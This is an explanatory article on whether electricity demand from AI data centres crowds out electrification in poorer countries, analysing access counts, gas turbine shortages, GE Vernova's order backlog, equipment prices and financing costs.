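# Competition between AI data centres and electrification in poorer countries

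## What do AI data centres and electrification each need from the power industry?

An AI data centre is a building or campus that houses the computers on which companies train and run artificial-intelligence models. The largest draw as much power as a big city, day and night. Electrification means bringing electricity to people who have none and using it to replace the fuel burned in homes, factories and vehicles. Poorer countries, here meaning low- and middle-income ones, are pursuing both. Their utilities buy turbines, transformers and fuel, and raise finance, in the same world markets as the builders of data centres. Since about 2024, concern has grown that AI will make these utilities wait longer or pay more.

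Whether it does depends first of all on what each buyer needs, and that follows from where each sits on the grid.

### How power reaches a user

Electricity reaches most users through generation, transmission and distribution. In a power station, steam, hot gas, water or wind turns the blades of a turbine, whose shaft spins a generator. Solar panels produce direct current without a turbine, and inverters convert it to the alternating current that grids carry. The simplest gas plant burns its fuel in a turbine much like a jet engine. A combined-cycle plant also uses that turbine's waste heat to drive a steam turbine, which generates roughly 50% more electricity from the same gas.

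A transformer at the station then raises the voltage to reduce the energy lost as heat in the wires. Power is voltage times current, and this loss grows with the square of the current, so sending the same power at ten times the voltage cuts the loss to a hundredth. Transmission lines run at 100,000 volts or more and connect substations that hold large power transformers and switchgear (the breakers that cut off a faulty line). A large transformer can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and factories build each one to order.

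Distribution covers the last few kilometres. Substations near towns lower the voltage, wires on poles or under streets carry the power to a neighbourhood, and a small transformer, often a drum on a pole, lowers the voltage again to that of a wall socket. A service wire and a meter complete the connection. Each of these parts is cheap, but a country needs millions of them.

Electricity supply has to match use at every moment. A grid therefore needs firm power, meaning electricity that users can rely on at any hour. This comes from plants that run on demand, such as gas, coal, nuclear and large dams, or from solar and wind with enough storage. Engineers measure power, the rate at which energy flows, in gigawatts (GW), and the energy used over time in terawatt-hours (TWh). One gigawatt running all year gives 8.76 TWh.

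A large data centre connects near the top of this chain, usually through a private substation that its operator builds on a high-voltage line. The site needs its own large transformers, switchgear, backup generators and batteries, and the load strains all of this equipment. *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, an April 2026 report from the International Energy Agency (IEA), projects that by 2027 a single advanced server rack, the size of a large refrigerator, will have a peak draw equal to that of 65 households. Training and running models also makes the draw swing widely and quickly, which is one reason the IEA thinks data centres could hold 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030. Some developers, mainly in the United States, plan to build gas plants on site rather than keep waiting for a grid connection.

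### How much electricity data centres use

Data centres of every kind used 485 TWh in 2025, just over 1.5% of the world's electricity. The IEA projected in April 2026 that they would use about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3%. Their consumption rose by 17% in 2025 while total electricity use rose by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

Data centres also run banking, video and cloud storage. The IEA classes those with large numbers of specialised chips as AI-focused, and expects their electricity use to more than triple by 2030, to about 465 TWh. That implies at most 155 TWh in 2025, so AI would account for at least two-thirds of the sector's growth. The agency barely changed its central figure for 2030 from a year earlier, because shortages of memory chips, turbines, transformers and grid connections made faster growth before then less likely. Some of these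 shortages also affect poorer countries.

The agency expects data centres to account for slightly less than 10% of the growth in world electricity demand to 2030. In the forecast carried by Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, world consumption rises from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030, an increase of 5,400 TWh. Data centres add 465 TWh, or 8.6% of that increase, and AI-focused ones alone account for about 6%.

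*Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, published by the IEA in February 2026, attributes nearly 80% of the growth to emerging economies, far more than to data centres. But that group includes China, which alone accounts for close to half of the world's increase. The other emerging economies account for around 30%, or some 1,600 TWh, about three and a half times what data centres add worldwide. The figures for emerging economies and data centres overlap, since a data centre in Mumbai counts towards both.

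AI's modest share of global demand growth is a poor guide to what it needs from the power industry, for two reasons. First, data-centre growth is geographically concentrated, and the IEA expects it to make up around half of the increase in United States electricity demand to 2030. Second, a buyer's share of demand growth is not a reliable measure of its share of any one equipment market. A buyer responsible for 9% of new consumption might order a far larger share of a year's gas turbines, orders for which rose 70% in 2025, and almost none of the world's pole-mounted transformers.

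### Two meanings of electrification

The newest IEA count puts the number of people without electricity at 720 million in 2025 (Cozzi, Wetzel and colleagues, 2026, *A record number of people in Africa gained electricity access in 2025*; reported in Øvrebø, 2026, *Rekordmange fikk strøm i Afrika*). Until recently, the usual figure was 730 million. The 2025 count was 15 million lower than the year before, the largest fall since 2020, and sub-Saharan Africa accounted for 8 million of that fall. Kenya, Mozambique, Senegal and Uganda did especially well.

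A second official count, which the IEA publishes jointly with the World Bank and other agencies, is lower. In June, the World Bank (2026) put it at 655 million people without electricity, more than 560 million of them in sub-Saharan Africa. That figure is for 2024, so the gap between the two counts is wider than it looks. Differences in method probably explain part of the gap. The World Bank has traditionally used household surveys, which pick up informal hook-ups and home solar, while the IEA has used the connections that governments and utilities report.

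The sources also disagree on sub-Saharan Africa's share of the people without electricity, which can safely be put only at between 80 and 90%. Camara (2026), in *Électricité, cuisson propre et panneaux solaires*, gave the IEA's latest figure as 90%. A year earlier the agency's figure was about 80%, or roughly 600 million people, according to Energize's *Electricity access stagnates as Sub-Saharan Africa remains most affected*. The number of people without electricity in the region fell in 2025, so the two shares are hard to reconcile unless the IEA has revised its series. In the joint count the share is 86%, up from 49% in 2010, according to allAfrica's *Sub-Saharan Africa Accounts for 86% of Global Electricity Access Gap* (2026).

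Progress is slow largely because populations are growing. Between 2022 and 2024, sub-Saharan Africa added an average of 42 million connections and 38 million people a year, allAfrica reported, so the number without power fell by only about 4 million a year. The remaining gap is mostly rural. In *Universal Electricity Access by 2030*, SEforALL, an organisation that promotes energy access, puts 80% of the gap in just 22 countries. SEforALL projects that 644 million people will still lack power in 2030.

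People without electricity mostly need local lines, small transformers and meters where a grid is near. Elsewhere, they need mini-grids (village-sized networks with their own solar panels and batteries) or rooftop solar systems. Grid extension and mini-grids made up almost 90% of new connections in 2024, Energize reported. The total cost is small by the power industry's standards. The IEA's *Financing Electricity Access in Africa* puts the cost of reaching everyone on the continent at USD 15 billion a year, whereas five technology companies invested more than USD 400 billion in 2025. Even where a line runs past the house, poor families often cannot afford electricity, according to the IEA's *Lack of capital presents a major impediment to universal electricity access*.

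In climate and industrial policy, electrification instead means raising electricity's share of all the energy that people and firms use. Technologies that already make economic sense could raise that share from 23% today to about 35% by 2035, according to IEA analysis described in *Cost-effective electrification could raise electricity share to 35 per cent by 2035* (Das, 2026). Turkey, as president of the COP31 climate summit in November 2026, pressed governments to adopt 35% as a global target. In allAfrica's *Electrification in Africa Means Closing the Energy Access Gap* (2026), the journalist Farai Shawn Matiashe contrasted that target with Africa's more basic aim of connecting people to electricity.

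In countries such as India, Vietnam and Indonesia, the main task is meeting rising demand. Industry needs large amounts of firm power. Air conditioning not only uses energy but also raises peak demand, and a grid must have enough plants and wires to meet that peak. These countries need large power stations, high-voltage lines and big substations, and in most of the world grid construction lags behind generation. The IEA estimates that annual grid investment worldwide must rise by about half from today's USD 400 billion to meet the demand it forecasts for 2030.

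The equipment lists compare roughly as follows.

| Equipment | AI data centre | Growing industrial economy | First-time household access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large gas turbines | Often, through the grid or on site | Often | Only indirectly, through the grid |
| High-voltage lines, large transformers | Yes | Yes | Only indirectly |
| Mid-sized transformers, switchgear | Many, on site | Yes | Some |
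| Pole-mounted transformers, local wire, meters | Hardly any | Yes | Yes, the bulk of the work |
| Solar panels and batteries | Yes | Yes | Yes, from village to rooftop size |

The needs of data centres thus overlap far more with those of a growing industrial economy than with those of a village without electricity. Data centres can still affect village electrification indirectly. A new line to a village is of little use if the grid has no power to send, and Øvrebø noted that frequent outages trouble homes and businesses in many African countries. If a utility cannot get a turbine or a large transformer, the shortage can affect newly connected households too.

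### One data centre in household terms

A 1 GW data centre running at an average of 85% of full load uses about 7.4 TWh a year (0.85 × 8.76 TWh). This equals the yearly consumption of about 15 million households using 500 kilowatt-hours (kWh) each.

Both inputs are assumptions. The IEA notes that operators fill their halls with servers gradually and often ask for a bigger grid connection than they need at first, so a nominal 1 GW site may draw much less in its early years. At 60% load, the figure falls to about 10.5 million homes.

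The 500 kWh is a round annual figure for a modest connected home. It works out to about 1.4 kWh a day, enough for lights, phones, a fan, a television and perhaps a small, efficient refrigerator. The IEA's threshold for access appears to be much lower. *Slow progress on access to electricity in Sub-Saharan Africa* (pv magazine, 2025) reports that solar kits of up to 10 watts don't meet the agency's definition, and a 10-watt panel with five good hours of sun a day yields about 18 kWh a year. The comparison would double to 30 million homes if each used 250 kWh a year, and halve at 1,000 kWh.

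If the 720 million people without electricity live five to a household, supplying each household with 500 kWh a year would take about 72 TWh a year, a quarter of one percent of world electricity consumption. Data centres added around 70 TWh of consumption in 2025.

That comparison shows only relative size. No power line runs from a gas plant in Virginia to a village in Niger, so switching off the data centre would not light any homes there. Only the inputs to a new power system could have gone elsewhere: turbines, factory slots, gas shipments and loans. Even those would help only if the village's utility had been ready to buy them. Universal access also requires so little energy that a world shortage of electricity cannot be why 720 million people lack it. Problems with wires, money and institutions are more likely causes.

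### How the worry arose, 2024 to 2026

For about 15 years, electricity demand hardly grew in advanced economies, and nearly all growth came from China and other emerging economies. Demand in advanced economies has since started rising again. According to the IEA, they accounted for 17% of world demand growth in 2024 and almost 20% in 2025, partly because of data centres. The agency's first special report on energy and AI, published in April 2025, listed scarce electrical equipment and slow grid connections as constraints on data centres, and discussed the particular difficulties of emerging economies.

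In the autumn of 2025 the agency reported that the number of people without electricity had fallen by only 11 million in 2024, compared with an average of 65 million a year between 2010 and 2019 (IIR, *World Energy Outlook 2025*). In November its director, Fatih Birol, said that growth in electricity use was "no longer limited to emerging and developing economies" (Fortune, 2025). Together, these reports might suggest a link between renewed demand growth in rich countries and slower electrification in poorer ones.

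In *Access to electricity stagnates, leaving globally 730 million in the dark* (2025), the IEA attributed the slowdown to population growth and to debts that were still high after the pandemic and the energy crisis that followed it. It did not attribute the slowdown to competition from data centres. pv magazine reported a similar list of causes that also included costly borrowing and shrinking development finance. Progress had already weakened after the pandemic, before data centres became a large source of new orders.

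Events in 2026 gave more reason to worry about this competition but made its effects harder to identify. In April the IEA reported that supply bottlenecks had tightened over the past year, with waits of two to three years for transformers and around five for gas turbines. By then the Hormuz crisis had cut off nearly 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas. Bangladesh and Pakistan, which depend on imported gas and are sensitive to its price, had to conserve fuel and so used less electricity, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026). Any study of power shortages in poorer countries that year has to separate the effects of AI from those of the war behind the Hormuz crisis.

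A record number of Africans gained electricity in 2025, although the agency had expected new connections in sub-Saharan Africa to stay roughly flat. This happened even as data centres raised their consumption by 17% that year, which counts against the idea that AI is already holding back first-time connections. The record is much weaker evidence about AI's effect on growing industrial economies, because a utility that failed to secure a gas turbine in 2025 would not have had power from it until about 2030 anyway.

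## How could a data centre in one country slow electrification in another?

Electricity rarely crosses oceans, and even neighbouring countries may trade little of it. In the West African Power Pool, which links the region's national utilities, only about 8% of the electricity crosses a border, according to the World Economic Forum. Buyers in distant countries therefore compete only for inputs that can be moved between countries: turbines, transformers, liquefied natural gas (LNG, gas chilled until tankers can carry it) and capital.

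Data centres can compete with electrification projects abroad for turbines, gas and finance. A manufacturer building a turbine for Texas could have used the factory time to build one for Vietnam. Gas burned in an American power station might otherwise have been exported by tanker. An investor who buys a technology company's bonds has less money to lend to an Indonesian power company. AI companies issued around USD 200 billion of debt in 2025, according to the IEA.

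The competition is often indirect. An American utility that expects new data centres may order turbines to supply them, so a Vietnamese developer trying to buy turbines competes with the utility rather than with the data centre companies.

Nearly all of this concerns growing industrial economies, and only indirectly households waiting for a first connection.

### Price, and what each buyer can bear

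Makers of large gas turbines can't raise output as quickly as producers of most goods, so buyers wait longer when demand rises. Wang and Xu (2026) reported in *燃气轮机第二梯队争抢AI电力缺口*, an article for the Chinese business magazine Caijing, that adding production lines and expanding the supply of parts for a turbine's hottest section takes three to five years. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie counted 110 GW of orders at the end of 2025, against factory capacity of 60 to 70 GW a year.

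How much new buyers displace existing ones depends on how much more makers build and how much less existing buyers order when the price rises. Suppose, for illustration, that a 10% price rise leads makers to build 3% more and existing buyers to order 7% less. The displaced share of any new demand is then 7 / (3 + 7), or 70%. Of 10 GW in new orders, 3 GW come from extra output and 7 GW from orders that existing buyers no longer place. The same formula holds for any small change. The displaced share is 100% if output can't grow at all, and zero if makers can expand freely at the same cost.

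As prices rise, the buyers who would earn the least from a purchase drop out, however much they need it. Gas turbine prices have risen fast enough to force buyers out in this way. *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that GE Vernova, one of three companies that make most of the world's large gas turbines, expects its 2026 orders to cost about 50% more per kilowatt (kW) than its 2025 orders.

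As an example, the price of a combined-cycle gas plant might rise from $1,000 to $2,400 per kW of capacity. These figures come from *Global gas turbine shortages add to LNG challenges*, an October 2025 study by the energy research institute IEEFA, which gives the earlier price as $700 to $1,000. IEEFA presents them as turbine prices, but the statement it cites is about whole gas plants. The new price is on the high side. Latitude Media reported research that put American plants due in 2030 or 2031 at $2,000 per kW or more, compared with $1,116 to $1,427 for plants due sooner.

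The IEA estimates that an AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kW, including the computers. The extra $1,400 is 3.5% of the lower figure. A site that generates all its own power also needs spare turbines, which bring its total generating capacity to between 1.3 and 1.7 kW for each kW of load and raise the share to between 4.6% and 6%.

A utility has to recover the same $1,400 from its customers. If the plant runs at 60% of capacity, each kW generates 0.6 × 8,760 hours = 5,256 kWh a year. To repay a sum in equal yearly amounts over *n* years at a cost of capital *r* (the yearly return that lenders and investors require), the utility pays the sum times r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n) each year. Over 20 years this gives:

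| Cost of capital | Yearly payment per dollar | Yearly payment on $1,400 | Divided by 5,256 kWh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12% | $0.1339 | $187 | 3.6 cents per kWh |
| 7% | $0.0944 | $132 | 2.5 cents per kWh |

The IEA assumes a 7% cost of capital for gas plants at data centres, while 12% here represents a riskier country. The same rise in the machine's price therefore adds 1.1 cents more per kWh for the riskier borrower. An increase of 3.6 cents per kWh would add $18 a year for a home using 500 kWh and about $360,000 a year for a textile mill using 10 million kWh. Both figures assume that customers buy all their power from this plant at full cost, but most utilities would average its costs with those of older, cheaper plants.

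Scarce turbines account for only part of the $1,400. Wood Mackenzie expects the turbine alone to reach $600 per kW by the end of 2027, up 195%, or about $400, since 2019. At a 12% cost of capital, that increase accounts for about 1 of the 3.6 cents. Latitude Media reported that transformers, steel piping, labour and construction contracts have also become more expensive, partly because of the pandemic and general inflation.

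Technology companies will also pay heavily to save time. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models a 100 MW data centre in the United States, worth about $10 billion over its life. A one-year delay costs the owner $543 million, while doubling the price of on-site turbines costs $168 million. The owner could therefore pay roughly four times the original turbine price to open a year sooner and be no worse off. This result depends on strong demand for AI. The model assumes that customers rent each high-end processor for $10 an hour, 70% of the time, and the paper describes its conclusions as tentative.

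A utility that has to wait an extra year for a 100 MW gas plant would lose only about $53 million of revenue, assuming the plant would run at 60% of capacity and sell power at 10 cents per kWh. The homes and firms that go without power may lose far more, but the utility can't include their losses in its bid.

### Places in the queue, and credit

Turbine makers also sell slot reservations, which hold a place in a factory's production queue before the buyer signs a full order. The payment is often non-refundable. Latitude Media reported that two Kentucky utilities paid GE Vernova $25 million to hold one turbine for a plant due in 2030. GE Vernova (2026) told investors in April that its slot reservations had grown from 43 to 56 GW in a quarter. By October it had sold slots for 2032, according to Ehsan, and its competitor Mitsubishi is signing contracts for 2031 to 2034, according to S&P Global.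 Earlier slots cost more, so a rich buyer can also pay to move up the queue.

Buyers who commit early and in bulk do best. Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, described new partnerships almost every week between turbine makers and North American utilities or hyperscalers (the companies that run very large data centres worldwide). Duke Energy, an American utility, signed one deal for up to 11 large turbines. An analyst quoted by the American Public Power Association argued that whether a gas project is viable now depends more on buying strategy than on fuel cost.

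A small country may buy one plant in a decade, through a public tender. Its lenders usually want a signed contract for the sale of the electricity before they release any money, and the utility can hardly promise a start date without a turbine slot. A $25 million fee is a real obstacle before the loans arrive. Investors faced a $22 million bid guarantee for one Vietnamese LNG plant, and such guarantees have been a major deterrent in the country, according to IEEFA.

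The turbine backlog can also delay maintenance in countries that aren't ordering new turbines. IEEFA found that turbine owners reported overhauls taking 350 days instead of the usual 120, and that small operators were the most exposed because manufacturers may serve their largest maintenance customers first.

A turbine maker with full order books can refuse customers who might not pay. Siemens Energy, the third of the large makers, screens its gas turbine orders strictly, Wang and Xu reported. A maker taking an order for 2031 wants to know that the buyer will be able to pay then. Hyperscalers have large cash flows. Many African utilities are losing revenue as factories and mines switch to private generators, according to the Energy for Growth Hub, a think tank. A government can guarantee a weak utility's payments, and international lenders often insist on this, but Vietnam's government has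 declined to do so for LNG plants. Some buyers in poorer countries are financially strong, however. PetroVietnam, the state oil company, secured two Mitsubishi turbines in 2025.

### Four conditions for crowding out

Crowding out means that one buyer's demand leaves another with less, or with the same thing later or at a higher price. For data centres to crowd out a power project in a poorer country, four conditions have to hold:

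1. Both buyers want the same item.
2. Its supply is fixed for the period in question.
3. The poorer buyer could otherwise have bought it.
4. No substitute of similar cost exists.

Data centres and utilities in poorer countries both buy gas turbines, but they compete mainly for the factory space, castings and skilled workers needed to make them, rather than for the same finished machines. S&P Global expects Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Vietnam to add about 20 GW of gas plant through 2030. A utility's combined-cycle plant needs a large turbine, while data centres that generate their own power tend to choose small, fast-starting ones. Makers also design a large turbine to spin at its grid's frequency, which is 60 hertz in America and 50 on most grids in Asia and Africa, so one built for Texas can't simply go to Vietnam.

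Turbine output can hardly grow over two years but can grow a great deal over ten, so whether supply is fixed depends on the period studied. A study of plants due in 2028 and one of plants due in 2036 could reach opposite conclusions from the same facts.

The hardest condition to establish is that the poorer buyer could otherwise have bought the item, because the purchase never happened. A turbine shortage has not yet delayed a project that has no lender and no contract to sell its power. But the two problems can compound, because a developer who takes an extra year to arrange finance may find that the next free manufacturing slot has moved back by several years.

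A solar or wind project usually takes about a year, Argus Media reported, while an LNG-fired one can take up to four, not counting the wait for a turbine. Even ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, which has gas to sell, acknowledges that costly turbines and LNG are pushing emerging economies to rethink their plans while cheap Chinese renewables flood the market. A country that builds solar plants instead may lose no electricity. But solar panels alone won't help if it lacks power through the night or during a cloudy week, and Wang and Xu note that today's storage mostly shifts power by a few hours. The harm from a turbine shortage could therefore range from very little to serious, depending on the grid.

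### The argument that early demand lowers later prices

AI demand could eventually help the countries that data-centre companies now outbid, because high prices raise profits, which attract investment and new competitors. *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026) describes how surging orders have drawn the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia back to the United States while the three largest turbine makers expand. Makers also learn to produce more cheaply as they produce more. Rich buyers can also take the risk on unproven technology. By the IEA's count, data-centre companies have signed agreements covering 45 GW of small modular reactors, nuclear plants built largely in factories. One data-centre operator has also ordered a battery project four times larger than the previous record-holder. On this argument, poorer countries would later buy proven equipment at lower prices,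 without having paid for the early mistakes.

Solar panels took roughly this course. From 2000, Germany guaranteed the owners of new panels a high price for their electricity for 20 years, and other electricity users covered the cost. Demand exceeded the supply of purified silicon, and in the mid-2000s panel prices stopped falling for several years. Then new silicon plants and Chinese panel factories opened, and prices fell sharply. Over the long run, each doubling of the total number of panels ever made has cut their price by about 20%. World capacity grew from about 1 GW in 2000 to over 1,000 GW in 2022, or roughly ten doublings. Ten successive cuts of 20% would lower the price by almost 90%, and the actual fall was somewhat larger.

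For AI to repeat this with turbines, makers would have to invest their high profits in new capacity, and past losses have made them wary. According to IEEFA, GE, the former parent of GE Vernova, spent $16.9 billion on the French company Alstom in 2015 because it expected a gas boom. Turbine sales then collapsed, and GE cut 12,000 jobs and wrote off $23 billion.

Costs would also have to fall as manufacturers gain experience. Solar panels are small and identical, and factories make hundreds of millions of them. Large turbines contain thousands of parts, some of which must withstand temperatures up to 1,700°C, and engineers have been refining them for decades. Even several record years add only modestly to the total ever built, so any fall in costs from experience will be slow.

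The delay also makes it harder for later price cuts to make up for higher prices now. Suppose a utility pays an extra $1,400 per kW now and buys the same amount of capacity again in ten years. At a 12% cost of capital, it breaks even only if the later plant is cheaper by $1,400 × 1.12^10, or about $4,350 per kW, more than the whole plant costs. If it buys ten times as much capacity later, the necessary saving falls to $435 per kW, still a large cut from the old price of $1,000. Poorer countries avoided this problem with solar because they bought few panels during the shortage, but many of them need turbines now.

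A slump in AI spending could bring turbine prices down sooner, because manufacturers would have more capacity than orders, as they did after earlier booms.

The argument applies better to batteries, because factories mass-produce them and poorer countries will need many. But data centres are minor customers. The IEA expects those in the United States to have 10 to 12 GW of batteries in 2030, compared with more than 90 GW of large batteries on the grid. AI spending could matter more for small nuclear reactors, which have few other buyers. The IEA expects the first of these reactors around 2030, and most of the agreements for them lack firm financing.

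## Who is buying the world's gas turbines?

Power companies are buying most of the turbines, in both rich and middle-income countries. Data centres account for about a fifth of the turbine capacity that GE Vernova has under contract. This share is a minimum, because utilities also order turbines to supply data centres. Whether there would still be a shortage without AI depends largely on how many turbines utilities are ordering for data centres.

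The shortage matters mainly to growing industrial economies, and only indirectly to households waiting for a first connection.

### Why three companies make most large turbines

Heavy-duty gas turbines are designed for power stations, where weight hardly matters. A compressor squeezes air to around twenty times normal pressure, and burning gas heats the air. The hot gas then flows through rows of blades, turning a shaft that drives the compressor and the generator. The largest models weigh several hundred tonnes and can each produce more than 500 megawatts (MW), or half a gigawatt.

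The hotter the gas, the more electricity a turbine gets from each unit of fuel. In the newest models, the gas is hot enough to melt the blades' nickel alloy. The blades survive because cooler air flows through channels inside them and out through tiny holes, and because a ceramic coating shields them. Foundries grow many of these blades as single crystals, since hot metal under load tends to stretch and crack where crystals meet. To form the channels, they cast the metal around a ceramic core, then dissolve it. Few foundries can do this reliably, and they also supply the makers of jet engines. This helps explain Wang and Xu's estimate that expanding the supply of hot-section parts takes three to five years.

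GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries have refined gas turbines for decades. Mark Nelson, an energy consultant, told Fortune that only a few companies can make the most efficient ones. Maintenance also protects the established makers, because a large turbine needs specialised parts and inspections for as long as it runs. Lenders also prefer models with long operating records. At the end of September 2026, GE Vernova's $197 billion order book included $93 billion of services, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). Those figures cover the whole company, including its wind and grid businesses, but they suggest how much income a newcomer without a fleet to service would lack.

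Skilled workers are scarce too. GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, said in April 2026 that the company would add about 1,800 production workers in the United States over 2025 and 2026, more of them in gas turbine factories than anywhere else (MarketBeat, *GE Vernova Q1 2026 Earnings Report*, 2026). Six months earlier, he had told investors that the company was using AI to help its engineers with a surge of requests for turbine control systems (*GE Vernova Inc ($GEV) Q3 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025).

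### How long the queue is

GE Vernova (2026) told investors in July that it had 116 GW of gas turbines under contract. Customers had placed firm orders for 53 GW and reserved production slots for the other 63 GW. The total had more than doubled since the spring of 2025, when it was 50 GW, according to Axios' *AI isn't only driver of gas turbine demand, GE Vernova exec says* (2025).

| Date | Firm orders (GW) | Slot reservations (GW) | Total (GW) |
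| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spring 2025 | 29 | 21 | 50 |
| End of September 2025 | 33 | 29 | 62 |
| End of December 2025 | 40 | 43 | 83 |
| End of March 2026 | 44 | 56 | 100 |
| End of June 2026 | 53 | 63 | 116 |

The queue has grown since then. Customers signed new agreements for 52 GW in the first nine months of 2026, ServerNews reported, and the company expects at least 130 GW under contract by the end of the year. Adding the 52 GW to the 83 GW at the start of the year, and subtracting about 12 GW for turbines shipped, gives roughly 123 GW at the end of September.

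At its planned production rates, GE Vernova would finish making the 116 GW early in 2031. The company was on track to reach a yearly rate of 20 GW in the third quarter of 2026, and it plans 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030, according to a July press release from GE Vernova (2026). If output rises evenly between those dates, the factories will make about 10 GW in the second half of 2026, then 22, 24, 27 and 30 GW in the following four years, for a total of 113 GW by the end of 2030. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) is consistent with this estimate, reporting in July that the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031. By October, as Ehsan found, it had sold slots for 2032.

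In April, Strazik put the wait for a turbine at about three years, while the IEA put it at around five. Both can be right, because a few early slots were still open. GE Vernova had about 10 GW left to sell across 2029 and 2030, and many customers had chosen a 2030 slot even though some 2029 slots remained. Strazik said the turbine is often not what holds a project up, since permits, fuel supply and construction can also take three years. GE Vernova has an interest in playing down its own delays, but customers' choice of later slots supports his point for at least some buyers.

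The price of a new turbine has risen along with the wait. In April, GE Vernova expected its orders in the first half of 2026 to cost 10 to 20% more per kilowatt than those in the last quarter of 2025. ServerNews reported that by October the increase was more than 20%. The company puts the increase for 2026 as a whole at about 50%, but this is relative to the 2025 average, so it probably includes rises during 2025.

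These prices take years to reach electricity customers. Most buyers whose turbines are arriving now agreed their prices before the sharpest rises, while buyers signing today will start paying off their plants around 2030. Manufacturers receive cash from reservations long before they deliver the turbines. In the first quarter of 2026, changes in working capital added $5.3 billion to GE Vernova's cash flow, mainly because customers made larger down payments.

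Paying early costs more for buyers with a higher cost of capital. If a utility pays $25 million four years before delivery, as the Kentucky utilities did for a 2030 turbine, the payment plus the forgone return comes to about $33 million by delivery at a 7% cost of capital. At 12%, the total is about $39 million.

### Why the counts disagree

According to Wood Mackenzie, buyers ordered 110 GW of gas turbines in 2025, when factories could make only 60 to 70 GW a year. Other counts can differ by tens of gigawatts, largely because analysts and companies define an order differently.

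GE Vernova's order total for the second quarter of 2026 depends on how reservations are counted. The company shipped 3 GW and turned 10 GW of reservations into firm orders, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026). Its firm backlog still rose by 9 GW, so it must have booked about 12 GW of firm orders. Reservations rose by 7 GW despite the 10 GW converted, so customers must have made about 17 GW of new reservations. Counting only firm orders gives about 12 GW for the quarter. Counting each new commitment once gives about 19 GW, because 10 GW of the firm orders had already been reserved. Adding all firm orders to new reservations gives about 29 GW, but counts that 10 GW twice.

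Capacity is just as hard to measure. GE Vernova's 20 GW is a yearly rate that it planned to reach in the third quarter of 2026, but it shipped about 7 GW in the first half of that year. Some counts may leave out small turbines, while others may include the steam turbines in combined-cycle plants, which add about half as much capacity again. Manufacturers' financial years also differ, with Siemens Energy's ending in September.

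### Who the buyers are

GE Vernova's 116 GW belonged to about 100 customers in 26 countries. Around 80% of the capacity was for what the company calls traditional customers, apparently utilities, independent power companies and industrial firms. The other 20% was for data centres. The company's statements in April and July make clear that the 20% is a share of gigawatts, although ServerNews, relying on a report by Data Center Dynamics, described it as a share of buyers.

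Middle-income countries are also in the queue. In the first quarter of 2026, GE Vernova signed agreements in Vietnam, Mexico, Brazil, the United States and Canada. In the third quarter of 2025, it sold its largest and most efficient models to customers in Mexico, Kuwait, Poland and Malaysia. In July 2026, Strazik listed active negotiations in the United States, Brazil, Qatar, Taiwan, Saudi Arabia and Mexico. None of these countries is in sub-Saharan Africa and none is a low-income country, although the company named fewer than half of its 26 countries. Middle-income buyers can still get slots, though the list doesn't show how many gave up.

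Customers buy the turbines for a variety of purposes. In May 2025 Eric Gray, who runs GE Vernova's gas power business, told Axios that industrialisation and electrification accounted for most of its orders, and that data centres were among the smaller sources of demand. Gas export terminals also use turbines to drive the compressors that chill the gas. GE Vernova has a reason to emphasise this variety, since investors worry about companies that depend on the AI boom. But it also sells electrical equipment to data centres and advertises that growth prominently, so it has little reason to hide demand from them.

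The share going to data centres has probably risen. In the spring of 2025, about a third of the company's 21 GW of reservations, or 7 GW, were for data centres, which made up at least 14% of reservations and firm orders combined. By mid-2026, data centres accounted for about 23 GW. The combined total grew by 66 GW over that period, of which data centres added at most 16 GW and traditional customers at least 50 GW.

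### How much of the shortage comes from data centres?

If GE Vernova's 20% holds for the whole world, data centres ordered 22 GW of the 110 GW in 2025, and other buyers ordered 88 GW. With a lower estimate of 100 GW for total orders, other buyers would have ordered 80 GW. Either amount is more than the 60 to 70 GW that factories can make in a year. On these figures, there would have been a shortage even if no data centre had ordered a turbine.

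The shortage would have been much milder, though. Orders exceeded capacity by 40 to 50 GW in 2025, and 22 GW is about half of that. A buyer responsible for a fifth of orders can account for half of the excess because the factories could have filled most of the other orders.

Data centres' 20% share of orders also limits how much of the recent growth they can account for. The 70% rise in orders that the IEA reports for 2025 covers turbines for every purpose, though some reports attribute it to data centres alone. If orders rose from 100 to 170, a fifth of the new total is 34, or 49% of the increase. This assumes that no turbines were ordered for data centres in 2024, so their true share of the increase was smaller. To account for the whole rise, data centres would have needed about 41% of all orders in 2025.

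The total could be near 41% if orders by utilities are counted too. GE Vernova said in April that 20% of its contracted capacity was "explicitly supporting data centers". If an American utility orders a turbine because it expects ten new data centres in its area, the turbine may well be listed under traditional customers. The same can happen when an independent company builds a plant and sells the power to a technology firm.

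If American utilities account for half of the traditional customers' capacity, they order 40% of the world total. If half of that is for data centres, in line with the IEA's forecast that data centres will make up around half of the growth in American electricity demand to 2030, it adds 20 percentage points to the data centres' direct share, bringing it to 40%. On these assumptions, world orders in 2025 would have been 66 GW without data centres, which the factories could have made.

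| Assumed share for data centres | Data centres' orders in 2025 (GW) | Other buyers' orders (GW) | Compared with capacity of 60 to 70 GW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 22 | 88 | Well above |
| 30% | 33 | 77 | Above |
| 40% | 44 | 66 | Within the range |

The excess disappears once the share reaches between 36% (if capacity is 70 GW) and 45% (if it is 60 GW). The 40% is only an illustration. Utilities also order turbines to replace old coal plants and to back up wind and solar power, so data centres' share of demand growth may overstate their share of turbine orders. GE Vernova, an American company with strong sales at home, may also have more data-centre customers than its rivals. But its 20% figure covers everything under contract, including contracts signed years ago, so data centres' share of new orders could be higher.

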